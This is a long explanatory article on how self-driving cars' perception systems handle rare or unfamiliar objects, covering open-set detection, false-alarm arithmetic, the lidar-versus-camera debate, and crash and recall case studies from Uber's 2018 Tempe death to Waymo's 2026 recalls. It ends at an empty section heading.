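In 2025, AI models still made errors when a scene's contents were unexpected. Li, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *ORIC*, asked GPT-5 and three other models 50 yes-or-no questions about which objects were present in images, with answers that suited the scene. They then asked 50 questions about the same images with unexpected answers. For a baseball field, they replaced "baseball bat" with "vehicle", which was present but unexpected. For a country scene with a cow, they replaced "truck" with "sheep", which was plausible but absent. GPT-5's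 score fell from 100 to about 61, not far above the score of about 50 expected from guessing. On a larger set of 2,000 questions with unexpected answers, it scored 78.6.

Some of the drop on the 50 questions may come from how hard the objects were to see, though Li and colleagues attribute it entirely to context because the images were the same. The objects were different, and a vehicle at the edge of a baseball field may be harder to see than a bat. In the larger set, the selection method chose the objects that were present from the smaller half of those in each picture, so size could explain part of that result too.

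*SpurLens* (2025), which tests how much a model's accuracy on an animal depends on a background cue, gives some evidence of improvement. For the ptarmigan, a kind of grouse, it reports an accuracy gap of 24 percentage points for Qwen2-VL and 6 points for the later Qwen 3.5. Most of the gaps for other animals also shrank, but the gap for the black grouse grew from about 9 points to 15. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 models on questions built around misleading cues, and the best answered 37.1% correctly. That score partly reflects the selection of questions, which started from ones GPT-4o had got wrong.

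Models released since these tests may do better. The tests used general-purpose models and mostly everyday photographs, so they are weak evidence of how often a detector in a car would make the same mistakes.

### Why more data helps slowly

In Peri's later experiments, adding camera images from outside the main dataset raised the score on rare classes by about 4 points. But however large a collection grows, a long tail leaves many kinds with only one or two examples. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020), the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman argued that a model must therefore memorise some single examples to be as accurate as possible. A lone strange example may be a labelling mistake or the only example of a real but rare kind, and the model can't tell which from the data. If it ignores all such examples, it will do badly whenever one of the real kinds appears again.

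How much that matters depends on how often these kinds return. An extension of the Good–Turing estimate gives

chance that the next encounter is of a kind seen exactly once ≈ 2 × number of kinds seen twice / number of encounters so far

The fleet in the earlier example had logged 10,000 encounters, with 15 kinds seen twice. The estimate is 2 × 15 / 10,000, or 0.3%, so a model that ignored single examples would put about three in every 1,000 future encounters at risk. If the tail were short, the estimate would be close to zero and the model could safely ignore single examples.

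Web image collections are far larger than any driving dataset, but they also have rare classes. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024), Udandarao and colleagues compared how often concepts appeared in the training data of image-and-text models with how well the models recognised them. Accuracy rose by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in the number of examples. If that amount were 10 percentage points, going from 40% to 70% would take 1,000 times as many examples.

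Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, in their essay for Mobileye, try to explain why learning slows down on rare cases. They start from the premises that most kinds of situation are rare and that driving often allows several correct actions, such as passing an obstacle on the left or the right, while a recording shows only the one the driver chose. In their small mathematical model, 90% of the examples are of one common type whose label is effectively a coin toss, and the rest are rare examples, each with a single correct label.

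The coin toss keeps the noise going. In Liu and Feng's account the noise should fade as the model masters the normal examples, but here the common examples keep producing random gradients even after the model has learned that the odds are even. If a rare example has probability *p*, its useful signal after *T* training steps grows in proportion to *pT*, while the noise grows in proportion to √(*T* / *d*), where *d* is the number of dimensions in the input. So

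signal / noise ≈ *p* √(*Td*)

and the model needs at least about 1 / (*dp*²) steps to learn the example reliably. An example that is ten times rarer needs a hundred times as many steps.

The effect on the overall error depends on how quickly the tail thins out. Suppose the frequency of the *i*-th most common rare example is proportional to 1 / *i*^*β*, so that a smaller *β* means a heavier tail. By their formula, halving the error takes 16 times as much data when *β* is 2, and 1,024 times as much when *β* is 1.25.

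The mathematical argument depends heavily on its premises. In it, the correct labels of rare examples can be set at random, so learning one reveals nothing about the others, whereas real wombats and kangaroos have a lot in common. Random labels suit a choice between left and right, but the correct label for a kangaroo is always the same. The argument therefore applies better to end-to-end systems, which learn to copy human driving directly from sensor data, than to object recognition.

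The essay's estimate that cutting a language model's error a hundredfold would take 10²⁰ times as much data also looks wrong. It relies on an exponent below 0.1, attributed to the "Chinchilla law". Hoffmann and colleagues, who published that law in 2022, fitted an exponent of about 0.28 for data, which gives about 14 million times as much.

Mobileye also has a commercial interest in the conclusion. The essay ends by directing readers to the company's "Meteor agent" as a way around the problem, so it is partly an argument for Mobileye's design. It does concede that end-to-end learning could still work with a smarter approach to data.

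### People learn from few examples too

People learn to drive without seeing millions of rare events. Liu and Feng put a human driver's training at less than 100 hours, which seems to be evidence against the idea that rarity is what makes learning hard.

A 17-year-old has had roughly 90,000 waking hours of experience before the first driving lesson. Learner drivers already know that animals are solid, move on their own and stay the same size when they jump. Someone who has never seen a kangaroo can use this knowledge when one hops onto the road. This earlier experience may be why people need few examples of a rare event.

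People also seem to recognize unfamiliar views better when they have more time to look. In Ollikka and colleagues' study, people recognized rotated objects almost perfectly when they could look for as long as they liked, taking two seconds on average to look and answer. When the image appeared for only 40 or 150 milliseconds, their accuracy fell towards that of the networks. Part of the human advantage may therefore come from extra thought about an unfamiliar view. A driver doesn't always have time for that, since a car at 100 km/h travels about 56 m in two seconds.

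Machines may still be able to acquire the same background knowledge. Gemini's near-human score on rotated objects suggests that very broad training can supply some of it, at least for naming objects in odd positions.

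## Noticing an object that the system cannot name

A car can avoid hitting a kangaroo without recognizing it as one, as long as the software registers that something solid is in the way. Engineers can try to achieve this by adding a test to the detector that flags unfamiliar objects, or by measuring which parts of the space ahead are filled, without identifying what fills them. Both approaches produce false alarms, and because unknown objects are so rare, even a low false-alarm rate can mean that most alarms are false.

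### Why a classifier has no answer for "unknown"

A closed-set classifier divides 100% of its confidence among a fixed list of labels, which is why it labelled the kangaroo in the earlier example a "cow" with 67% confidence. Softmax calculates this confidence only from the gaps between the raw scores, so doubling the scores from 2, 1 and 0 to 4, 2 and 0 raises the confidence in "cow" to 87%, and tripling them raises it to 95%. A kangaroo with clearly visible fur and legs might produce such scores if the classifier relies on those features to recognise cows.

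Adding "unknown" to the list of labels doesn't solve the problem on its own. The classifier would have to learn the new label from examples, which could include only objects that engineers had already thought to collect.

Training also usually teaches detectors to treat unknown objects as background, as Li, Chen and colleagues point out in *CODA*. If a dog crosses the road in a training image and nobody has drawn a box around it, training penalises the detector for drawing one.

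### Scoring how unfamiliar an object is

Open-set recognition allows the software to answer "none of the known labels". Many methods calculate how familiar an input *x* looks and compare the result with a threshold. Schmidt and colleagues write the score as *δ*(*x*) and the threshold as *λ*:

*x* is familiar if *δ*(*x*) ≥ *λ*, and unfamiliar if *δ*(*x*) < *λ*

Developers often set *λ* so that 95% of familiar inputs pass, which means accepting false alarms on the other 5%.

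The simplest score is the highest class probability:

*δ*(*x*) = the largest of *p*₁(*x*), *p*₂(*x*), …, *p*ₖ(*x*)

where *p*₁ to *p*ₖ are the classifier's confidence scores for its *k* labels. With a threshold of 90%, this flags the kangaroo that scored 67% as a cow but misses the one that scored 95%.

Energy uses the raw scores *z*₁ to *z*ₖ directly, before softmax discards their overall level:

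*E*(*x*) = −ln(*e*^*z*₁ + *e*^*z*₂ + … + *e*^*z*ₖ)

Low energy means that at least one label matched well, so the familiarity score is −*E*(*x*). Raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 give an energy of −2.4, while −8, −9 and −10 give 7.6. Softmax turns both sets into the same percentages, so energy can flag an object that matched none of the labels when the highest class probability cannot. Energy still misses a kangaroo that strongly matches "cow".

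Other methods measure distance in feature space. Before calculating its raw scores, a network condenses an object into a list of numbers called features, and training examples of the same class tend to have similar features. If feature *j* has an average of *μ*ⱼ and a standard deviation of *σ*ⱼ among the cows in the training data, an object's distance from the cows is

*D*(*x*) = √(sum over all features of (*f*ⱼ(*x*) − *μ*ⱼ)² / *σ*ⱼ²)

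The software calculates this distance for every class and flags the object if even the smallest distance is large. A fuller version, the Mahalanobis distance, accounts for features that vary together. This approach can miss an unknown object because the network learned its features to separate the known classes. If fur and legs are enough to tell cows from cars, a kangaroo may be close to the cow class.

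For unknown objects, Schmidt and colleagues build on networks that estimate how much evidence there is for each label at every pixel. With evidence values *κ*₁ to *κ*ₖ, the uncertainty is

*u* = *k* / (*κ*₁ + *κ*₂ + … + *κ*ₖ)

In the usual version, every *κ* starts at 1, so a pixel with no evidence for any label has an uncertainty of 1. With three labels and 27 units of evidence for "cow", the uncertainty falls to 3 / 30, or 0.1. The software then groups uncertain pixels into possible objects. Schmidt and colleagues note that many competing methods use additional training data containing unfamiliar objects. The extra data may help these methods with similar objects, but it weakens the claim that they can recognise something truly new.

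### How many unusual objects do detectors find?

Li and colleagues built CODA to measure how well detectors find unusual objects on real roads. They selected 1,500 scenes from three driving datasets recorded in Germany, Singapore and China, and marked nearly 6,000 objects in 34 classes, including dogs, strollers and wheelchairs. Each object had to be in the car's path or about to enter it, and had to belong to an uncommon class or be an unusual example of a common one.

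The test used standard detectors trained on three other driving datasets. The best reached a mean average recall of 12.8%, compared with 40.4% on images from the dataset it was trained on. Average recall is the share of marked objects for which the detector draws a box, averaged over increasingly strict rules about how closely the box must fit. Under the loosest rule, the best detector found 25.2% of the marked objects. Labels didn't affect the score, so a detector that drew a box around a dog and called it a car still got credit.

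Many of CODA's objects are not rare, which makes the result less discouraging. Traffic cones, barriers and similar equipment make up a majority of them, and they count as novel mainly because common training datasets don't label them. Labelling more of this equipment is easier than finding more examples of rare objects such as kangaroos. But the detectors also had trouble with unusual examples of familiar classes such as cars and cyclists. Average recall on these was more than 21 percentage points lower than on ordinary test images, though some of that drop may come from unfamiliar cameras and cities.

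Open-set recognition helped only a little. ORE, a detector that uses energy to separate unknown objects from the background, scored 8.3%, compared with 6.8% for a standard detector of similar design. ORE's score was 3.4% when Li and colleagues counted only the objects from uncommon classes that it had marked as "unknown". All these detectors date from 2022 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

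Recall also does not measure false alarms, so a detector can improve its score by drawing more boxes. The design that scored 12.8% drew an average of 86 boxes per image in one test, compared with 21 for a more selective design. When Li and colleagues allowed only ten boxes per image, no detector scored above 5.7%.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that one camera frame in 100,000 contains an unknown object, and that a detector catches 95% of them and raises a false alarm on 5% of the other frames. Out of 10 million frames, 100 contain an unknown object, and the detector flags 95 of those. It also flags 5% of the remaining 9,999,900, or about 500,000. The chance that an alarm is real is therefore

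95 / (95 + 499,995) ≈ 1 / 5,300

At a 5% false-alarm rate, a car that processes ten frames a second would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average and meet an unknown object about once every three hours. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.001% for half of the alarms to be real.

A false-alarm rate of 5% may be optimistic. Both networks that Schmidt and colleagues tested on Lost and Found had higher rates, although those were per pixel and don't translate directly into rates per frame.

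The construction of CODA is a real example. Li and colleagues used software to search a million scenes from the Chinese collection ONCE for possible unusual obstacles. It flagged roughly 100,000 scenes, and people checking them kept 1,057, or about one in 95, even though scenes with such obstacles were about 100 times as common as in the calculation above. That was good enough for sorting recordings, since it saved people from looking at the other 900,000 scenes, but a car that braked at every flag would have far too many false alarms.

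Tracking can remove many false alarms by requiring an object to appear in several frames. The table below uses the same rates and assumes that the detector's errors are independent from frame to frame. It also assumes that one in every 100,000 groups of frames contains an unknown object, which appears in every frame of that group.

| Frames that must be flagged | Unknown objects caught | False-alarm rate | Share of alarms that are real |
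|---|---|---|---|
| One | 95% | 5% | 0.02% |
| Three out of three | 86% | 0.01% | 6% |
| Four out of five | 98% | 0.003% | 25% |
| Five out of five | 77% | 0.00003% | 96% |

These figures are too optimistic, because successive frames are nearly identical. A shadow that looks like an animal in one frame will probably look like one in the next. If one false alarm in ten comes from something that keeps triggering the detector, such as a shadow or a strange road marking, 0.5% of groups will pass even the strictest test, and only about one alarm in 650 will be real. Tracking therefore works well against errors that flicker on and off, but not against persistent ones.

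At ten frames a second, waiting for four more frames also takes 0.4 seconds, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 11 m.

Tracking can still help with persistent errors if the software checks how the object moves. As the car approaches, a real obstacle should stay in one place on the road or move as an animal could, while a reflection may shift with the car. The software can also ignore anything outside the car's path. A second sensor with different weaknesses might help more, since a shadow on the road doesn't change how long a laser pulse takes to return.

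### Detecting obstacles without labels

Lidar can reveal an obstacle without a list of object types. Each laser return is a point in space, and a group of points above the road suggests that something is there. The search software for CODA begins this way. It finds the ground, removes the points on it, and groups the remaining points that belong together.

To do this, it draws a line between the points hit by two neighbouring laser beams and measures the angle between that line and the longer beam. If two beams 0.2 degrees apart hit points 20 m and 20.05 m away, the angle is about 54 degrees, and the software treats the points as parts of one object. If the second point is 25 m away, the angle is less than one degree, so the points probably belong to different objects. The calculation is the same whether the object is a cow or a kangaroo.

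The complete search software did much better than the detectors on 309 CODA scenes that had been selected without it. A box counted only if its overlap with the marked box was at least half of the total area the two covered. The software found 44.9% of large unusual objects and 23.8% of medium-sized ones, while Faster R-CNN, a standard detector, found 8.3% and 6.7%. Of the two anomaly detectors, one did better on large objects, finding 21.8%, and the other did better on medium-sized ones, finding 9.0%. But the search software isn't entirely free of learned categories, because it uses trained networks after the grouping step to discard buildings, vegetation and common road users. It also had the advantage of lidar data.

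A pair of cameras can measure distance too. A nearby object shifts more between the two views than a distant one, and the distance is

distance = focal length × gap between the cameras / shift in pixels

If two cameras are 30 cm apart and have a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an object 30 m away shifts by 10 pixels between their images. An error of half a pixel in either direction would put the estimated distance between 28.6 and 31.6 m. At 100 m the shift is only 3 pixels, and the same error gives a range of 86 to 120 m. The software must also find the same spot in both images, which is difficult on a plain or dark surface.

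Many systems combine such measurements in an occupancy grid, which divides the surroundings into small cells and estimates the chance that each is filled. When a laser pulse returns from 30 m away, the cells along its path are probably free and the cell at 30 m is probably filled. The cells behind it remain unknown. Each new measurement multiplies the odds that a cell is filled:

new odds = old odds × *p* / (1 − *p*)

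where *p* is the chance that the cell is filled according to that measurement alone. A cell starting at 50% that receives three returns, each with *p* = 70%, reaches 93%. If a fourth pulse then passes straight through, with *p* = 30%, the estimate drops to 84%. This calculation assumes independent errors as well, so a repeated error can make the grid wrongly certain.

A kangaroo in mid-hop would appear in a three-dimensional grid as a group of filled cells with free space underneath. The software would not need to assume that the animal's feet were on the ground, an assumption that probably caused Volvo's distance error.

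Some newer systems use a neural network to estimate which space is occupied from camera images. They don't need to name an object, but they learn from examples, so unfamiliar objects can still cause errors. The distance network that van Dijk and de Croon tested also had no list of labels, and it registered a refrigerator and a dog as flat road.

### What looks solid and what looks passable

Some things that fill the space ahead of a car are harmless to hit. Steam from a manhole, exhaust on a cold morning or a drifting plastic bag can reflect enough laser light to look like an obstacle. A car that brakes hard for steam risks being hit from behind. Radar can help with steam, since radio waves mostly pass through it. But to tell a bag from a rock, the software has to know something about what the object is, which label-free detection was meant to avoid.

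Water and holes cause the opposite error. Still water can reflect a laser pulse away from the car like a mirror, so the sensor receives no return. Software that treats missing returns as free space will then mark the water as passable. A flooded road looks flat in a camera image, which gives little information about the water's depth. Waymo cars have driven onto flooded roads.

A hole is hard to detect because little of it is visible from a distance. For a sensor at height *H*, a hole of width *w* at distance *d* exposes only the top *H* × *w* / *d* of its far wall. With the sensor 1.8 m above the road, a half-metre-wide hole 20 m away exposes just 4.5 cm, while a half-metre-tall box at that distance is fully visible. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* lists a car driving into a hole in a car park among four low-speed incidents involving Tesla's driverless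 Cybercab. The incident doesn't establish that perception was at fault, and two of the four incidents were not attributed to Tesla's software.

Systems can also miss small obstacles. Li and colleagues removed lidar points near the ground, partly to get rid of tin cans and small branches, but this could also remove a small animal. Laser beams separated by 0.2 degrees are 14 cm apart at 40 m, so only one row might hit a kitten 15 cm tall.

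### Cameras, lidar and grey kittens

Tesla's driverless taxis rely on cameras, while Waymo's latest cars each carry 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars. In October 2026, when Tesla moved the closing time of its Austin service from 10 pm to 11 pm, its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that the main remaining problem was avoiding pets at night, "grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark". His comment became part of a public argument about sensors. *Musk says Tesla's robotaxis still cannot reliably see pets at night* (Popa, 2026) went somewhat further than Musk did, though the early closing time suggests that Tesla was not yet confident.

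In *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night*, Lambert (2026) argued that lidar was the obvious answer. A camera needs reflected light and contrast between an object and its background, and a grey kitten on a dark road provides little of either. Lidar supplies its own light and measures distance, so it works in darkness, even when the kitten is the same colour as the road.

Musk replied that cameras work very well in the dark if the AI uses the "photon count", according to Potter's *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night*. He presumably meant the sensor's raw measurements of light, before ordinary image processing discards some detail. DonanımHaber reports in *Elon Musk'tan robotaksi itirafı* that he had posted an image made this way earlier in the year as evidence of the cars' night vision.

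If each pixel receives about 100 photons from the road, the count varies randomly by about 10, the square root of 100. A kitten 10% brighter than the road adds 10 photons per pixel, which is no larger than the noise. But if the kitten covers 100 pixels, it adds 1,000 photons in total against noise of about 100, and good software could detect it. Headlights help by adding more light. If the kitten is exactly as bright as the road, counting photons more carefully won't separate the two, and the software has to rely on other cues, such as shadows and movement.

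In August 2026, Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, showed footage of children and dogs running on a dark street. The lidar tracked them clearly, but the cameras tracked them poorly, according to the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala (2026). Infobae's *En video* (2026) reports that Tesla later published videos of its robotaxis encountering hazards such as loose pets. Each company chose what to show, so the videos do not show how often its cars fail. Waymo's fleet of about 4,000 cars operates all night, which is better evidence that its sensors are adequate in the dark, but does not show that they detect every small animal.

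Self-driving cars have missed some animals or reacted to them too late. *Elon Musk calls Waymo cars ‘pet destroyers’* (Price, 2026) reports Musk's remark and his promotion of an update for detecting animals at night. Waymo reported at least nine crashes involving animals to the US road safety regulator between July 2025 and July 2026, according to a Daily Mail article reproduced in Ghanamma's *Elon Musk calls Waymo robotaxis ‘pet destroyers’* (2026). Tesla reported one, involving a robotaxi with a human supervisor. Dagens PS's *Koppla husdjuren* reports that Waymo's cars have killed a cat and fatally injured a dog in San Francisco. Lidar cannot detect an animal that is hidden from it, and Waymo said, according to the same article, that these animals appeared suddenly and from difficult angles.

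Tesla's robotaxis have driven too few miles for the crash counts to show that they are safer around animals than Waymo's. Infobae gives 3.3 million autonomous miles for Tesla's robotaxis and more than 271 million for Waymo's up to June 2026. Waymo's total covers more than the year of the crash counts, but if it drove half of those miles in that year, it had about one reported animal crash per 15 million miles. If Tesla's cars hit animals at the same rate, they would average 0.2 crashes over 3.3 million miles, so a record with none would be unsurprising. Musk says Tesla has solved the kitten problem, but he gave no data on how well the update works.

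Musk has also argued that lidar and radar reduce safety because sensors can disagree, a problem he calls sensor contention. Disagreement does force a choice between missing more objects and raising more false alarms. Suppose a camera detector and a lidar detector each catch 95% of unknown objects with a 5% false alarm rate, and their errors are independent. If the car responds when either one raises an alarm, it catches 99.75% of the objects, but the false alarm rate rises to nearly 10%. If it responds only when both do, it catches about 90%, and the false alarm rate falls to 0.25%. If one frame in 100,000 contains an unknown object, about one alarm in 280 would be real when both detectors must agree, compared with one in 5,300 for a single detector used alone.

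A second sensor can therefore reduce missed objects or false alarms, depending on how the software combines the two sensors, and a more selective rule for combining them could reduce both. Peri's results support this, since checking lidar detections against a camera more than doubled the score on the rarest classes. Sensor contention is a reason to combine the sensors carefully, but a weak argument for leaving lidar out. Cost was once a stronger argument, but the carmaker Rivian now puts lidar at "a few hundred dollars" per vehicle, according to Potter.

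## Recognising a hazard and still responding wrongly

Detecting an obstacle doesn't guarantee that a car will avoid it. In several of the best-documented failures on public roads, the sensors registered the hazard in time, but the software then mislabelled the object, mispredicted its movement, lost its record of it or chose the wrong response. Identifying which step failed matters because a better sensor won't help a car that detects a flood and still drives into it.

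### The 2018 death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the system first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash, when the car was roughly 100 m away and travelling at about 45 mph. On a dry road, a car can stop from that speed in about half that distance, even with a one-second delay before braking.

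The software first labelled Herzberg a vehicle, and later an unknown object and a bicyclist. It tracked her until the crash but never correctly predicted her path. *Blind Spot*, an account on the training company DeepLearning.AI's website, explains that the software reset its tracking each time the label changed. Each reset left the tracker with a single position, which is not enough to detect movement. At a walking speed of 1.4 metres per second, Herzberg would have covered about 8 m in 5.6 seconds, nearly the width of the road's two through lanes. Software that had kept all her positions could have detected that she was crossing, whatever label it gave her.

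*Blind Spot* reports that, with 1.5 seconds left, the software planned to steer around her as if she were standing still. It abandoned that plan moments later, when the lidar data indicated a moving bicycle on a collision course.

The last error was in planning. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the system determined that a collision was imminent and that braking within its normal limits could not prevent it. Uber's design did not allow emergency braking that could make a crash less severe but not prevent it, and relied on the operator instead. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the 39 mph impact. If the system had started braking hard at 1.2 seconds, the car would have hit Herzberg at about 19 mph, assuming a 0.2-second delay and then a deceleration of 7 m/s².

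*Blind Spot* reports that Uber's developers had disabled emergency braking and steering because these functions behaved erratically. During tests, Uber had also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking. This reduced the risk of sudden, needless braking, but it also removed the car's last means of responding to a real emergency.

The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It also criticised Uber's safety culture and its decision to cut the test crew from two people to one. Pedestrians were not especially rare at the site. A one-day count three months later recorded 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists along about 500 feet of the road, though a nearby music event probably raised the numbers. Herzberg was a familiar kind of road user, but she was walking with a bicycle far from a crosswalk, a combination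 the software handled badly.

Fortune (2019) reported that Uber later told investigators its revised software would have identified the pedestrian and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. This is Uber's own claim about a crash it had already studied, and it gives little indication of how the software would handle another unusual crossing.

### What Waymo's recalls cover

Waymo's robotaxis have no operator to take over, and the company has filed at least eight safety recalls since February 2024. Waymo writes the filings and the regulator, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), publishes them, so they are good evidence of what the company admits but are not independent investigations. Such a recall usually means a software update, and the cars can often keep driving in the meantime.

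The filings don't sort errors by processing step, so the last column below is an interpretation of the filings and of press accounts of them.

| Recall | Cars | Problem | Step that probably failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 444 | Hitting a pickup truck towed backwards | Prediction |
| June 2024 | 672 | Hitting a utility pole | Classification (how harmful a collision would be) |
| 2025 | 1,212 | Hitting gates and chains | Detection |
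| December 2025 | 3,067 | Driving past stopped school buses | Prediction, which misled planning |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Driving into floodwater | Planning |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Entering freeway construction zones | Classification, planning or both |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entering closed freeway lanes | Probably classification |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Moving off against a police officer's signal | Memory |

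### Chains, a pole and a cat

Only the crashes into gates and chains look like simple failures to detect an object. Between 2022 and 2024, Waymo's software sometimes failed to detect thin or nearly stationary objects, and its cars had at least seven low-speed crashes, according to NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes*. Nobody reported an injury.

Lidar has difficulty detecting a chain because the gaps between its laser beams widen with distance. If the beams are 0.2 degrees apart, the gap reaches 2 cm at about 6 m. Beyond that, a level chain 2 cm thick can hang between two rows of beams without reflecting either. Real chains sag and laser beams have some width, so a few points will often land on the chain, but the software may discard such a small group as noise.

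On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car was pulling over in a Phoenix alley when it drove into a wooden utility pole. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists the conditions for such a crash, including that the perception system gave the pole a low "damage score" and that the map showed no hard road edge between the pole and the driving surface. The filing doesn't define the score, but it was presumably an estimate of how much harm a collision would do. A car needs some such estimate to avoid braking for every plastic bag, but an error in it can lead the car to drive into a solid object. Waymo updated its maps, which helps only with poles it has mapped, and its software, which could help with others.

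The public evidence doesn't establish which step failed when a Waymo car killed KitKat, a cat, in San Francisco in late 2025. Video shows the cat under the stationary car for several seconds before the car pulled away, while a woman crouched beside the car and tried to coax the cat out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school*. The sensors may have been unable to see beneath the car, or they may have detected the cat as it approached and the software may have dropped it from the scene once it was out of view. The video fits poorly with Waymo's statement that the animals its cars hit had appeared suddenly. Critics argued that a human driver would have noticed that something was wrong. The woman's behaviour was a clue, but the software would have had to infer why she was crouching beside the car to use it.

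### Two wrong predictions

On 11 December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove into a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the Waymo's lane. The tow truck carried on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions were at low relative speed, and nobody was hurt, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024).

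The filing attributes the crashes to a wrong prediction of the pickup's movement, which Waymo (2024) traced to the persistent mismatch between the directions in which the two trucks were pointing. Neither document gives the calculation, but such an error could arise if the software assumed that the pickup would move in the direction its wheels pointed, as vehicles normally do. If a truck is travelling at 10 metres per second and the software assumes it will move off at an angle of 20 degrees, the predicted position after two seconds is nearly 7 metres to one side. The lane would then appear to be clearing, even though the tow truck was pulling the pickup straight ahead.

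This was a rare scenario involving familiar objects. The second collision also shows a drawback of giving every car the same software. When a human driver makes a mistake like this, the next driver would not normally repeat it, but the second Waymo had the same flaw as the first and received no warning from it.

The school-bus recall also involved a prediction error, but in a much more common situation. US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such a bus and then drove on too early. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars had a long-standing feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. With the new method, the software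 sometimes calculated that the Waymo was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the older feature then moved the car out of the way.

So detection could work correctly and the rule could be sensible, yet combining them with a new prediction method produced an illegal manoeuvre. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions connected with this behaviour. The new release had introduced the fault, which shows that an update meant to improve a system can also create new failures.

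### Losing an officer's signal

A memory failure led to one of the two recalls that Waymo filed on 19 November 2026. On 8 May, a Waymo car stopped when a police officer directing traffic signalled it to. Crossing traffic then hid the officer. When the intersection looked clear, the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that emerged from behind an obstruction, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, explains that the software had recognised the signal correctly but did not adequately retain it while the officer was hidden.

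A crash report that Waymo submitted in May probably describes the same event. According to a copy of the report, Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), officers were directing traffic at an intersection in Austin, Texas. The Waymo stopped, waited for cross traffic to clear, and drove into the intersection, where it collided with a car that an officer had waved through. The report lists the Waymo's speed as 8 mph and no injuries. It does not mention that an officer had told the Waymo to stop, so a reader could easily have taken the crash for an ordinary misjudgement. It also states that the car was within its approved operating conditions.

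Retaining a stop signal is hard because the signal has to expire at some point. A car that keeps obeying it after the officer walks away or traffic lights take over will block the road. The software has to distinguish an officer who is hidden from one who has left, which requires it to keep a record of a person it can't see. The software in Austin lost the meaning of a gesture after the person who made it went out of view, whereas the software in Tempe lost a pedestrian's earlier positions while she was still in view.

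Waymo began sending an update in mid-September and finished on 6 November, six months after the crash. It told the regulator it knew of no other collision with this cause.

### Driving into water

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio, Texas. The car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed", according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* reports that the flood then swept the car away.

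The car had detected the water, so the difficulty of detecting still water doesn't explain this case. It may not have determined how deep the water was. Slowing down is a reasonable response to a puddle, where the main danger is losing grip at speed, but it helps little in deep or fast-moving water, which can carry off a slow car too.

When software is unsure, it can compare the likely costs of each option. Driving on makes sense only if

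chance that the water is too deep × cost of entering deep water < cost of stopping

Suppose the software estimates a 5% chance of deep water, and that entering it would destroy a $100,000 car. The expected loss from driving on is $5,000 even with nobody inside, far more than the cost of most delays. But if the car stops on a fast road, another may hit it from behind. That risk may be why the defect concerned higher-speed roads, though the filing gives no reason.

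Waymo responded the same day by changing its maps and weather controls to keep its cars away from fast roads that might flood. It told the regulator that it was still developing a final remedy. The changes reduce how often its cars encounter floods, but not how they respond to them.

### Construction zones and the California freeway ban

The freeway incidents were more frequent. In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones six times, five of them on the same day. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was under way. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, or given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. In the second case, a car might recognise a row of cones and still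 drive between them to avoid something it ranked as more dangerous. The filing doesn't specify which cause applied to each of the seven cars.

Waymo stopped freeway trips, improved the software's recognition of construction zones, changed the order of priorities and made the cars slow down when they might be in one. It began resuming freeway trips on 25 June.

Between 1 October and 6 November, Waymo cars were involved in eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes. The company tightened its operating limits on 6 November, according to Tiền Phong, but three more cars entered a construction area on 9 November. Such a limit depends on knowing where the closures are, and roadworks can start or move at short notice.

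In another incident, a Waymo tried to overtake a rolling roadblock. In a rolling roadblock, police cars with flashing lights weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, usually so that crews can clear something from the road ahead (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). The Waymo briefly used the shoulder before police blocked it, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Hogan recalls that his first rolling roadblock confused him, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police because the officer swerving in front of him clearly didn't want to be passed.

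In mid-November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. A department spokesperson quoted by Rivers called the operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering zones where people were working. Waymo then stopped freeway trips across the United States and filed the closed-lane recall alongside the one about officers' signals. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, the company was still working on a remedy on 20 November. Rivers found that this was still the case ten days later.

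### Do the repairs hold?

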